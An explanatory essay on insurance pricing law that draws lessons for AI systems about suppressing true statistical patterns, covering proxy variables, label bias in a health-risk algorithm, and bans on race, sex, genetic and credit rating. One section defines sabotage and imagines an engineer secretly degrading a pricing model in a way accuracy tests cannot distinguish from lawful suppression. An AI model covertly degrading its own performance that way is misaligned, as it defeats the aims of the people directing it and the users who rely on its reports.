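# When an AI System Should Be Made to Ignore a Real Statistical Pattern: Lessons from Insurance Law

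## How insurers set prices, and what it means to ignore a true pattern

Insurers set prices by predicting what each customer will cost them, but the law forbids them to use some facts that would improve the prediction. For example, young men on average make more and larger car insurance claims than young women, but since 21 December 2012 insurers in the European Union have not been allowed to charge a new customer more for being a man.

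People who build or run AI systems face the same conflict. A system trained on past cases learns whatever patterns predict the outcome, and some of those patterns involve sex, race or health. Someone then has to decide whether the system may use them. Insurers, regulators and courts have argued over that question for more than a century.

The gap in claims between young men and young women is real. Oxera's *'Equality' in insurance pricing* (2013), an article by a consultancy that has worked for insurers' associations, describes it as common to all EU countries. In the German figures, the gap is wide at 18 and gone by 40. In Australia, where insurers still price by sex, the insurer AAMI told The New Daily (2023) that men in certain age brackets cost it more in claims than women of the same age. Police data show a similar gap in collisions. Transport Scotland's *Reported collisions by road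 type and severity* puts the 2024 rate for car drivers aged 17 to 25 at 1.7 collisions per thousand men and 1.1 per thousand women. Those rates are per person, not per mile, so part of the gap may be due to young men driving more. An insurer can use the gap without knowing the explanation, since it pays for the crashes either way. A signal is the information a trait carries about an outcome when the link between them is real and not due to chance.

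### How an insurer builds a price

A driver with a 1 in 20 chance, in a given year, of a crash that costs £8,000 has an expected loss of £400, which is the chance multiplied by the cost. Alone, she will lose either nothing or £8,000. If 10,000 such drivers each pay £400 into a common fund, and their crashes are independent of one another, the fund should pay for about 500 crashes, and the total will be close to that. The standard deviation of the cost per driver (roughly, how far it tends to fall from the average) drops from about £1,740 for one person to about £17 for the group. This arrangement, called pooling, leaves each person's expected loss unchanged and removes most of the uncertainty, as Frees and Huang (2021) explain in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*.

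In that fund, the lucky members pay for the unlucky ones, and nobody knows beforehand who will be lucky. If half the members instead have a 1 in 10 chance of the same crash, their expected loss is £800. If everyone pays £600, the safer drivers pay £200 every year toward other people's risk.

Insurers avoid this by sorting customers into risk classes, groups whose members have similar expected losses. They sort by rating variables, facts about a customer that help set the price. Oxera's *The Use of Gender in Insurance Pricing* (2010), a report for the Association of British Insurers, lists the usual ones for a British car policy. They include the driver's age, sex, marital status and occupation, the years since the driving test, past claims and convictions, the value of the car, the postcode and where the car is parked overnight.

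To turn these facts into a price, an insurer estimates how often each kind of customer claims (frequency) and how much a claim costs (severity). The usual tool is a generalised linear model, a form of regression that in insurance typically yields a set of multipliers. *Considerations for Managing Potential Bias in Pricing Models* (Weiss, 2024) illustrates the arithmetic with a simulated car portfolio, where the baseline is 0.02 claims per policy. The multipliers are 1.9 for a driver aged 25 or under, 1.5 for a territory dense with vehicles, and 2 for a recent speeding ticket. A driver with all three has an expected 0.114 claims, nearly six times the baseline. The insurer multiplies this by the expected cost of a claim to get the expected loss, then adds its overheads, reinsurance and the cost of the capital it must hold.

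The effect of one variable can also depend on another. In the British price quotes that Oxera collected, sex made a large difference at 17 and none from 35 on, so a model that used a single multiplier for "male" would be wrong at most ages.

Competition pushes insurers to keep looking for better variables. In the earlier example of the mixed fund, everyone pays £600. If a rival finds a way to tell the two kinds of driver apart, it can offer the safer ones £450. They leave, and the rival makes £50 on each before the cost of sorting. The first insurer now has only drivers who cost £800 and pay £600, so it must raise its price or lose money. Frees and Huang call the rival's move cream skimming. Oxera explains that using the new variable is profitable only if finding the safer drivers costs less than the saving they bring, here £200 each.

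An insurer that gave up a good predictor on principle while its rivals kept it would be in the first insurer's position. A law that binds every insurer removes that particular threat, because no rival can use the variable either. This is one reason to expect legislatures to impose such restraint more often than single firms adopt it themselves.

### Actuarial fairness and the American rule

Insurers sort customers on the principle of actuarial fairness, which holds that each customer should pay in proportion to expected claim cost. Frees and Huang describe this as paying for one's own risk and only one's own risk. Insurers can't fully achieve this because they can't observe a driver's own risk, only the average for people who share the same recorded facts. A careful young man therefore pays the average for young men. The fair price also depends on the data available. In the mixed fund, £600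 was the actuarially fair price for everyone until someone found the variable that split the group.

American insurance law makes this principle a legal standard. Each state regulates its own insurers, but most use nearly the same wording, which also appears in a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the regulators' joint body. Under the Rhode Island Legislature's *Rate standards*, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if, within practical limits, price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". The Arizona Legislature's *Rate standards* say that a rate that does reflect those differences is not unfairly discriminatory.

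So "unfair" has a technical meaning here, close to "inaccurate". An insurer can lawfully charge our two kinds of driver £400 and £800, but charging both £600 when it could easily tell them apart fits the wording less well. An insurer also doesn't have to show why a variable predicts losses. Florida's insurance commissioner once tried to ban sex, marital status and school achievement as rating variables, arguing that they lacked a causal link to losses. A state appeal court rejected the argument in 1983 and treated predictive accuracy as the test. *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (Shapo, 2020) cites that ruling among several to the same effect.

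Legislatures write bans on predictive variables as exceptions to a general rule. In Rhode Island, an insurer may classify risks "in any reasonable way" except by race, color, creed or national origin. The Nebraska Legislature's *Standards for rating systems and prospective loss costs* (2023) starts from the same general rule, then forbids classes based on race, creed, national origin or religion, or solely on a long military deployment abroad. The general rule already prohibits price differences that don't reflect cost, so these bans would add almost nothing if the variables predicted nothing. They matter when a variable does predict cost, or when an insurer could plausibly argue that it does. Defenders of a ban therefore need a reason other than inaccuracy. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Discrimination* (2024), legislatures make such exceptions when they judge that a factor's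 social unfairness outweighs the benefit of its predictive value.

The Academy distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably. A price difference is unfair if the statistics do not support it, unlawful if a law forbids it, and unjust if society finds it undesirable. Pricing by race from accurate data would be unlawful in Nebraska but not "unfair" in the actuaries' sense.

### False, badly measured and true correlations

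People who want a variable removed from a model often say that the correlation is wrong. That can mean quite different things, and how removing the variable affects accuracy depends on which meaning applies.

Sometimes the correlation is false. Insurers ignore hair colour, presumably because red-haired and brown-haired drivers are equally risky, as Frees and Huang suggest. A small insurer might still find, by chance, that its red-haired customers crashed more in a year with few claims. Dropping hair colour will improve next year's predictions at no loss to anyone.

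A correlation can also be real but badly measured. Weiss gives a made-up example with two groups of drivers, A and B, that both cost an insurer an average of 100 per driver. Drivers with speeding tickets cost 250 in both groups. About 12% of group B have a ticket, compared with 9% of group A, and drivers without tickets cost 80 in B and 85 in A. Weiss suggests this is likely because police watch B's neighbourhoods more closely, so more of A's speeders go uncaught. A model that uses only tickets charges every unticketed driver about 83. On Weiss's figures, group B then pays roughly 103 on average and group A roughly 98, although both groups cost the same to insure.

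Something like this may happen with real driving records. The Academy cites an analysis of 14 years of North Carolina traffic data in which Black drivers were 63% more likely than white drivers to be stopped, although they drove less. It infers that Black drivers will have more violations on record than white drivers of similar risk. That inference is reasonable, but the figure is for stops, not tickets. If driving records do mismeasure risk, the remedy is to measure it better, which would make prices both more accurate and more even.

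The hard case is a correlation that is real and well measured. In another of Weiss's examples, drivers in both groups cost the insurer 150 where traffic is heavy, 100 where it is moderate and 75 where it is light. More of group B live in heavy traffic, so B costs 114 on average and A costs 105. An insurer can close the resulting gap in premiums by ignoring traffic and charging everyone 108, but then drivers in light traffic pay 33 too much and drivers in heavy traffic pay 42 too little. This is suppression, which means deliberately preventing a system from using a signal it has or could infer.

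Suppression has a price that can be written down. Let Y be a customer's claim cost, X the facts an insurer may use, and D a protected attribute, meaning a trait such as sex or race whose use the law forbids or restricts. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, define the best-estimate price as E[Y | X, D], the expected cost given everything known. Of all prices computed from X and D, it has the smallest average squared error. If the insurer drops D and charges E[Y | X], the average squared error grows by

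E[(E[Y | X, D] − E[Y | X])²],

the average squared gap between the two prices. That quantity is the accuracy cost. It can be zero, when D adds nothing to X, but never negative. In the mixed fund, with nothing else to tell the drivers apart, every price is off by £200 and the accuracy cost is 200², or 40,000 in squared pounds. (The result assumes that the insurer knows the true averages. With little data, dropping even a real predictor can sometimes help.)

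Removing a false correlation or correcting a bad measurement should improve predictions for new customers, while ignoring a true correlation should make them worse. Comparing the accuracy of predictions before and after the change is therefore a rough way to tell these cases apart, but it works only if the outcomes were recorded accurately.

The EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex requires insurers to ignore a true correlation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), EU law used to exempt price differences based on "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data". The EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption, without requiring proof that the data were bad, because an open-ended exception defeated the aim of equal treatment.

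Deleting a protected attribute does not always delete its signal, because permitted variables that correlate with it, called proxy variables, may still carry some of it. Engine size is a proxy for sex, since men on average drive more powerful cars. The Commission still allows insurers to price by engine size because it is a true risk factor in its own right. It does not allow them to price car insurance by the driver's height or weight, presumably because these would be useful mainly for guessing the driver's sex.

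Two legal terms describe this distinction. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others, whatever the reason. Engine size has that effect on men, and traffic density would have it on group B if B were a protected group. Proxy discrimination is the narrower case in which the neutral variable is useful because it correlates with the protected attribute, as body weight would be. Commentators disagree about whether American insurance law applies to either one. Shapo, who has worked as both a regulator and a lawyer, argues that no controlling state insurance law treats disparate impact as unfair discrimination. Weiss sees a Colorado law, Senate Bill 21-169, as the start of a move toward treating it as such.

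### Alignment, sabotage and the same lost accuracy

Two terms from AI research describe possible reasons for a loss of accuracy. Alignment means that a system pursues the actual aims of the people entitled to direct it, including the limits they set on its methods. Sabotage means making a system perform worse in a way that goes against those aims or contradicts what its users were told.

Two hypothetical insurers have the same customers and the same pricing model. The first works in a country that forbids pricing by sex, so its managers, intending to obey the law, tell the engineers to suppress the signal. The second works in a country that permits it. Its managers want the most accurate prices they can get and believe they have them, but an engineer who hopes the company will fail has secretly made the same change. Both models now undercharge young men and overcharge young women by the same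 amounts, and the models may be identical line for line. Testing them against the year's claims would reveal the same shortfall in each, but not which company's managers had wanted the change.

The first insurer may still know about the pattern that its pricing model leaves out. The Commission's guidelines let insurers collect and store data on customers' sex and use it to work out how much money to set aside for future claims. Insurers may also aim their advertising at women to attract a mix of drivers who cost less to insure. In health insurance, they may consider sex when judging what a family history of breast cancer means for an applicant. But insurers may not let sex itself affect an individual's premium. An insurer can know quite precisely how much more its young male drivers will cost, and set that money aside, but it must quote the same price to a young man and a young woman whose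 details are otherwise identical.

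## Checking what a correlation is evidence of

Before deciding whether a model should ignore a pattern, someone has to check that the pattern is what it appears to be. Four questions help, asked in this order. Does the link hold in new data? Does it hold once the model includes other variables? Does the recorded outcome match the outcome that matters? Would the link still hold if people acted on it?

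### New data and other variables

Suppose an insurer tests 200 facts about its customers that have nothing to do with claims, and keeps any that pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. About ten will pass by luck. If the insurer tests those ten again on another year's claims, nearly all should fail, because each has only a 1 in 20 chance of passing again. Statisticians call this data dredging. The NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a guide for state regulators, lists it among the subjects that need more guidance, since it may produce false positives and less accurate models.

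Small groups raise a similar problem. The NAIC warns that a generalised linear model treats its data as fully reliable, however little there is. A multiplier based on a handful of drivers can therefore look as reliable as one based on thousands, but a wide margin of error shows that it isn't. The new data should also come from the place where the insurer will use the model. For example, hurricane losses should affect prices only where hurricanes can occur.

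A link that holds in new data may still be standing in for something else. Shapo recounts an argument by the chair of an NAIC working group on artificial intelligence, who wanted home insurers to look for a better variable than the age of a house, such as the condition of its roof and wiring. Old houses presumably produce more claims because their roofs leak and their wires fail. In a model that already includes roof and wiring, age may add very little, and the insurer could drop it at almost no loss of accuracy. (Shapo objects to letting regulators demand such swaps for every variable, because that power would have no clear limit.)

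### A model that predicted cost well and need badly

Many large US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Some chose participants using an algorithm that gave each patient a risk score. It automatically picked out everyone at or above the 97th percentile and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, with input from their doctors. Senator Wyden (2024) identified Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, as the developer.

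In 2019 the physician Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors compared these scores with the patients' health records. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The algorithm worked by that standard, but at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

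The algorithm predicted spending, which its designers had chosen as a stand-in for need. Black patients on average get less treatment for the same illness, so their care costs less. A Black patient whose care costs $5,000 is, on average, sicker than a white patient whose care costs the same.

Of the patients whom the algorithm picked out automatically, 17.7% were Black. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias, which NIHCM explains as the share if the Black and white patients in that group had been equally ill. The higher figure is a benchmark, not the output of a corrected model. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target cut one measure of the bias by 86% according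 to Chicago Booth and by 84% according to NIHCM.

Testing the original algorithm on new patients would not have exposed the problem, because the new records would also have measured spending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) call this problem label bias in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. It arises when the label, the outcome a model learns to predict, differs systematically from the outcome people care about.

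With label bias, giving a model more information can make it worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had modelled on the originals and released. One model had 150 predictors. The other had 128, all about current health, and left out past spending, age, sex and race. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model would have enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It would also have enrolled more Black patients.

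The reason is easiest to see in symbols. Let Y be the outcome that matters, such as illness, and let W be the amount by which an added variable moves the model's prediction. A theorem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove implies that the variable changes the average squared error, measured against Y, by

E[W²] − 2E[WY].

The first term is the error added by changing the predictions at all, and the second is the error removed when those changes go in the same direction as the truth. If the model learned from the right outcome, E[WY] equals E[W²], and leaving the variable out increases the error by E[W²]. If the model learned from the wrong outcome, E[WY] may be smaller. Once it falls below half of E[W²], including the variable makes predictions of the right outcome worse, even though it still improves predictions of the recorded outcome. A team that measured accuracy only against spending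 would see accuracy fall when it dropped the variable.

Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He urged public health programmes to require developers to state what their products predict, so that nobody could sell a prediction of cost as a prediction of need. Checking for the problem may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that identified the least biased prediction target using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records.

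### Speeding tickets as a rating variable

Speeding tickets predict claims, but who gets one also depends on policing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cai and co-authors, who used mobile phone movements to measure how much people actually sped. After adjusting for speeding, the number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods. This is more direct evidence of the effect of policing than the North Carolina figures on traffic stops, which did not measure speeding.

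Unlike the hospital algorithm, a car insurance model can predict a sound outcome, since the insurer really does pay the claims. The flaw is in one of the inputs, the driver's ticket count. Suppose police catch 1 in 50 speeding trips in one neighbourhood and 1 in 100 in another, and the roads are equally dangerous. Two tickets then suggest about 100 speeding trips by a driver in the first neighbourhood and about 200 by a driver in the second. If the insurer trains its model on claims and includes the level of policing, the model can learn to charge the first driver less. If the insurer trains it to predict future tickets, the model will learn to charge the first driver more, because that driver will get more tickets for the same driving.

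An insurer that instead deleted tickets altogether would lose what they reveal about speeding.

### Acting on the link

Basing prices on a correlation gives customers a reason to change their behavior. A surcharge for tickets may persuade some drivers to slow down, which should reduce claims. Others may hire a lawyer to get the ticket dismissed, which leaves them just as likely to crash. The more drivers do that, the less useful a clean record will be for predicting claims. Customers can't change their age to get a better quote, so age should go on predicting claims whether or not it causes them. A correlation that persists after people act on it is therefore not necessarily causal.

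Decisions can also create the data that later seems to justify them. Obermeyer warned the senators about software that learns from past decisions to deny insurance claims. If people denied some patients' claims unjustly, the software will deny similar claims, and its denials may enter the next set of training data. The pattern would then hold in new data partly because the software helped produce that data. Checking the pattern against cases that people decided without the software would be a better test.

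### Does an insurer have to explain why a variable works?

In 2020 an NAIC task force advised regulators to ask insurers for a "rational explanation" of each variable in a model. The task force defined this, in a passage Shapo quotes, as a plausible account of how the variable connects to real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to losses. An educated layperson should be able to follow the account, but proof of causation was "neither practical nor expected". An earlier draft had asked for a "logical and intuitive" relationship. The R Street Institute, in *CAS Task Force Draft White Paper, Exposed 6-12-2020* (2020), welcomed the softer wording because sound predictors can be counter-intuitive.

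The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) had already objected to a draft in March 2020. NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* relied on predictive accuracy, the test the Florida court had applied in 1983, and argued that regulators could not add a causal test by publishing a white paper.

The insurers' best argument is that a causal test would exclude variables almost everyone accepts. A past crash, for example, does not cause the next one. Immaturity may well cause young drivers to crash, but insurers can't measure it consistently, whereas they can check a date of birth. Shapo takes both examples from the actuarial literature. He also cites the American Academy of Actuaries, which told the NAIC in 2002, during a debate over credit-based insurance scores, that any finding of causality is a theory drawn from a strong statistical relationship.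 He thinks the "plausible narrative" the task force wanted was a weaker causal test, and that vague words such as "obscure" left too much to each regulator's opinion.

The task force's best argument was that good statistics can mislead. It hoped an explanation for a correlation would give regulators more confidence that it was not "spurious, temporary, or limited to the specific datasets". *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives a medical example, a model of stroke risk whose significant predictors included sinusitis, accidental injury and screening for colon cancer. These predictors had little to do with strokes and instead showed that a patient used a lot of health care. A reviewer would probably have missed this by checking only the model's accuracy, but might have discovered it by asking why sinusitis should predict a stroke.

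The insurers have the stronger case on chance correlations. Testing a correlation on new data is better than asking for an explanation, since people can invent a plausible one for almost anything. Accuracy tests can't show that a model predicts the wrong thing, but asking for an explanation may not expose that error either. Many reviewers of the hospital algorithm would have accepted the explanation that sick people cost more, and Obermeyer and his co-authors thought cost was a reasonable choice on some level. They found the error by measuring health directly. An insurer setting prices wants to predict what it will pay, and its records show what it has paid. NAMIC's position is therefore more convincing for insurance prices than for medicine or policing.

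The task force did not settle the dispute. In the version it adopted, the NAIC said it was not changing the legal standards and left the question of how much causality matters to possible later guidance. In a draft manual, the NAIC (2025) explains that its staff review models for state regulators but do not recommend accepting or rejecting any variable. NAMIC has kept to its view. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Risk-Based Pricing*, Klarkowski (2025) argues on its behalf that fairness in insurance means matching price to risk.

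### Four classes of correlation

The checks help to sort correlations into four classes.

| Class | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Red-haired drivers crash more in one small insurer's records | The link disappears in new data |
| Real, but aimed at the wrong target | Low past spending, read as a sign that a patient needs little help | It predicts the recorded outcome better than the outcome that matters |
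| Real, and the result of past injustice | Low past spending, read as a sign that a patient will cost little | It predicts the right outcome, but history shows that unfair treatment helped to create it |
| Real and causal | Drivers in heavy traffic make more claims | Claims change when traffic changes and other things stay the same |

Low spending appears twice because its class depends on what the model is for. A hospital choosing whom to help needs to know who is ill, while a health insurer setting premiums needs to predict spending. If the law let the insurer price by race, it could accurately predict lower costs for Black customers than for equally ill white customers, partly because Black customers had trouble getting care.

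The last two classes can overlap. A neighbourhood may have old wiring because of past discrimination, but the wiring still starts fires. None of the four checks can detect the injustice, so someone has to investigate how the pattern arose. Whether that history is a reason to ignore an accurate prediction is a moral question.

Removing a chance correlation is not suppression, because it carries no signal. Removing any of the other three would be, because they carry real information about some outcome. When the target is wrong, the first remedy is to measure the right one. If nobody can measure it, leaving out some real predictors may bring the model's predictions closer to it, as it did with the hospital data. When the target is right and the data are good, suppression makes the model less accurate, whether the correlation comes from past injustice, causation or both.

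## Which predictive variables insurers have been forbidden to use, and why

Legislatures and courts have forbidden insurers to use race, sex, genetic test results, credit history and marital status, even though this makes their predictions less accurate. In most of these disputes, both sides agreed that the variable predicted claims, and what they disagreed about differed from one variable to the next.

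### Race

In the 1880s, American companies sold small life policies to working families, who paid a few cents a week for enough cover to bury a relative. In 1881 Prudential, one of the largest sellers, cut the benefits on policies for Black adults by a third but kept the weekly premium the same, so a Black customer paid 50% more than a white customer for each dollar of cover. Prudential cited the higher death rate among Black Americans, and the difference was real. Life expectancy at birth in 1900 was about 48 years for white Americans and 33 for Black Americans, according to official tables.

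In 1884, Massachusetts forbade life insurers to distinguish between white and Black customers in premiums or benefits. Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the state legislature, had introduced the bill. The act also required an insurer that rejected a Black applicant to supply a doctor's certificate stating that the reason was health, not colour. Opponents of the bill cited the difference in death rates between Black and white people. Supporters answered that figures shaped by slavery were a poor guide to how long free people would live. Connecticut, Ohio, New York and Michigan passed similar laws within ten years.

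Prudential responded by discouraging its agents from seeking Black customers in those states. The laws governed what an insurer charged and how it treated applicants, but not where it looked for business.

Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at Prudential, defended race-based pricing in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896). He used death rates from many official records to show that Black Americans died younger, often of tuberculosis. He argued that poverty and bad housing could not explain the gap, so the cause had to be inherited, and better conditions would not close it. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois attacked this explanation in a review the next year. He pointed out that several European cities had death rates as high as those of urban Black Americans, which Black heredity could not explain.

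An insurer needed only Hoffman's first step, because it paid for a death whatever the cause. Du Bois's objection therefore did not make Prudential's prices any less accurate, but it did weaken the claim that the gap was permanent. Later figures support him, since the difference in life expectancy had shrunk from about fifteen years to four by 2019. In terms of the four classes above, this correlation was real, aimed at the right target, and at least partly the result of injustice.

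Race-based premiums outlasted the first ban by more than a century. Some companies kept selling separate policies by race into the 1960s. In 2000 the insurer American General agreed to pay about $206 million to settle claims over such policies, and customers were still paying premiums on some of them.

Most state rating laws flatly bar the use of race, religion and national origin, as the American Academy of Actuaries told Maryland's legislature. Such bans were once justified by doubts about the statistics. Schwarcz (2020), in *Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*, explains that they now rest on the idea that an insurer should not penalise people for belonging to certain groups, even if membership predicts risk. Penalising people for their race would deepen existing inequalities. He adds that courts and regulators read the bans very narrowly, so they prohibit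 little beyond putting race into a model or deliberately building a stand-in for it.

### Sex

Women on average live longer than men, so a pension that pays both the same monthly sum costs more to provide to a woman. In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees cover the difference. Relying on mortality tables and its own records, it required them to pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men on the same wage.

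The Los Angeles water and power department required female employees to pay more than men into its pension plan because women live longer on average. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that this broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by sex. The Court accepted that women live longer on average, but many women die younger than the average man, and they had paid the higher rate too. Justice Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying a person whom it does not fit.

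Taken alone, that argument would abolish all risk classes, since every class contains people unlike its average. Title VII limits the argument to race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and protects individuals rather than groups. The Court treated sex the same way as race. It observed that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy by race too, and that a law meant to make race irrelevant at work could not allow lower take-home pay on that basis.

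The department also objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court replied that people at lower risk subsidise those at higher risk in every insured group. Employers already covered "the flabby and the fit" on the same terms without anyone calling it unfair.

Arizona's pension plan for state employees also used sex, but to set payments instead of contributions. Men and women contributed equal amounts, but the companies Arizona had chosen to run the plan paid women less each month. Nathalie Norris, a state employee, stood to receive about $320 a month from age 65, while a man with the same contributions would have received about $354. In *Arizona v. Norris* (1983), the Court ruled that this too broke Title VII, even though the difference was in the payments and private companies had drawn up the tables. Both rulings apply only to employers. When a woman buys an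 annuity on her own, the seller can still base the price on her sex.

The EU has barred insurers from pricing by sex since December 2012. The rule followed a challenge by Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, to a Belgian law that let life insurers do so. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the EU exemption on which that law depended, because the exemption had no end date. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had argued more broadly that insurers were using sex as a stand-in for habits and working conditions that were harder to measure, and that convenience did not justify the substitution. The Court did not adopt her argument. *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*, a review of laws and pricing models by Xin and Huang, treats the unisex rule as an example of solidarity, the principle that groups should share risks even where the data would justify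 separate prices.

American states have both imposed and lifted bans on predictive variables. From 1985, Montana was the only state to forbid pricing by sex or marital status in every line of insurance, according to Sellers (2026) in *Married drivers can get a discount says Montana*. Its legislature repealed the ban in 2021, and a district court upheld the repeal on 10 March 2026. The plaintiffs had argued that the repeal burdened single, divorced and widowed people. The judge held that the state needed only a legitimate interest, because Montana's constitution gives marital status no special protection, and that a competitive market with prices matched to risk was such an interest.

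California banned insurers from using sex to price car insurance on 1 January 2019. The California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates* (2019) justified the ban on the grounds that rates should depend on "factors within a driver's control". This principle differs from the one in *Manhart* and is broader. Applied consistently, it would also forbid pricing by age, which most states allow.

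### Genes and health

Few variables predict as strongly as some genetic tests. A person with the full mutation for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, will almost certainly develop it if they live long enough. Harmful variants of the BRCA1 gene raise a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer from about 13% to over 60%.

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to use genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. The act counts family medical history as genetic information, and it binds employers too. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. (Florida extended a similar ban to those three in 2020.)

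One of Congress's reasons, largely separate from fair pricing, was that people who feared losing their insurance might avoid tests that could help them or refuse to take part in research. Frees and Huang describe people staying out of genetic research because they fear being denied life insurance, one of the types of insurance the act doesn't cover. They compare this with American laws that stop insurers from basing prices on whether someone has been abused by a partner. If reporting an assault could raise a victim's premium, some victims would avoid the doctor and the police. In both cases the variable predicts claims, but using it would discourage people from doing something valuable and would also reduce the data available.

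Other countries have drawn the line in different places.

| Country | Rule on genetic test results | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The 2008 act bars their use in health insurance | Life, disability and long-term care insurance, unless a state forbids it |
| Canada | A 2017 act makes it a crime to demand a test, or its results, as a condition of a contract; the Supreme Court upheld it in 2020 | Family history |
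| United Kingdom | Under a 2018 code between the government and the insurers' association, insurers do not require predictive tests or, with one exception, ask for their results | Huntington's results for life cover above £500,000; family history; tests that diagnose an existing illness |
| Australia | A 2019 industry moratorium covered life policies up to A$500,000; the government announced a full ban in 2024 and introduced a bill in November 2025 | Family history; under the moratorium, results for larger policies |

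The British and Australian limits on policy size are meant to reduce adverse selection, which occurs when high-risk customers buy more insurance, or low-risk customers leave, because the price does not reflect risk. Someone who knows they carry the Huntington's mutation, for example, has a reason to buy a very large life policy at the ordinary price. The limits let most people keep their test results private while capping how much high-risk customers can gain from knowing something the insurer does not.

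Family history is a coarser version of the same information. The child of a parent with Huntington's has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. An insurer that knows about the parent but not the child's test result will therefore set a price between the accurate prices for a carrier and a non-carrier. Canada's ban still allows this pricing, so an applicant with an affected parent may pay more because of a gene that insurers may not ask about.

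The Affordable Care Act, passed in 2010, went much further for American health insurance by listing the permitted variables and forbidding all others. Since 2014, insurers selling to individuals or small employers may vary the price only by age, tobacco use, area and whether the policy covers one person or a family. They may not use sex or, most importantly, existing illness, which is probably the best predictor they have. Before the act, people with serious illnesses often could not buy a policy they could afford.

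Two of the permitted variables, age and tobacco use, are capped. As *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing* explains, insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times what they charge a 21-year-old, and tobacco users at most one and a half times what they charge others. States may set tighter limits. If a plan costs a 21-year-old non-smoker $300 a month, it can cost a 64-year-old non-smoker no more than $900 and a 64-year-old smoker no more than $1,350. Estimates usually put medical spending at 64 at nearly five times the level at 21, so insurers can charge older customers for only part of the difference, and younger customers pay for the rest.

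Congress expected many healthy people not to buy insurance at such prices, so the Affordable Care Act included subsidies and a tax penalty for going uninsured. Congress later cut the penalty to zero.

### Driving, credit and marriage

California also limits car insurers to a list of permitted variables, but it ranks them. Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires insurers to set premiums by a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, "in decreasing order of importance". Other factors must count for less than those three, and insurers may use them only if the state's insurance commissioner has approved them and they have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". The California Court of Appeal's *Ison v. Lara* (2026) describes the scheme. Using any factor without approval counts as unfair discrimination, even if it predicts losses well.

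The ranking is itself a form of suppression. If an insurer's data gave some optional factor more influence than years of experience, the insurer would have to reduce that factor's weight to match the order of importance voters had decided on.

*Use of Rating Factors*, part of the California Code of Regulations since 1996, also bans any factor based "in whole or in part" on race, language, colour, religion, national origin, ancestry, age, political affiliation or sexual orientation. Insurers are still required to use years of driving experience, which must convey a good deal of information about age because most people learn to drive at a similar age. A plausible reason to accept this is that experience itself makes people better drivers.

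Car insurers in California cannot use credit history to set prices because it is not on the state's list of permitted factors. Hawaii and Massachusetts also bar it for car insurance, and Maryland bars it for home insurance. Most other states allow it with conditions, such as a rule that insurers may not refuse a customer solely because of credit. There is strong evidence that credit history predicts claims. The Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2007 that credit-based insurance scores, which insurers compute from credit records, effectively predicted car insurance claims. It also found that Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average. Critics object mainly to this disparity and to the unfairness of charging a careful driver more after an illness or a lost job. Washington State's insurance commissioner tried to ban credit scoring by regulation, but a judge ruled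 in 2022 that he lacked the authority.

Marital status is the newest variable in dispute. Sellers reports that married drivers in the United States pay on average 8% to 15% less than single ones. Individual gaps can be larger. In an April 2025 test reported by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, GEICO quoted a single 50-year-old with a clean record $331.40 for six months of cover, and a married driver with the same profile $250.40. Experts in the Montana case testified that married people may drive more miles but less recklessly, and the industry often cites New Zealand research in which people who had never married had nearly twice the injury risk of married people.

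California has allowed car insurers to use marital status as an optional factor in setting premiums since 1996. Adamma Ison and other unmarried drivers went to court in 2022 to end this. Without disputing that marital status predicts losses, they argued that Proposition 103 requires insurers to obey the state's main civil rights law, to which the legislature had added marital status in 2005. On 16 July 2026 the California Court of Appeal rejected the claim by two votes to one. The civil rights law confers no right that is "conditioned or limited by law", and the majority held that the older, more specific insurance regulation was such a limit. The dissenting judge, Alison Tucher, wrote that the commissioner's powers did not include "the right to pick and choose among the state's civil rights laws", as quoted in an article that Consumer Watchdog republished.

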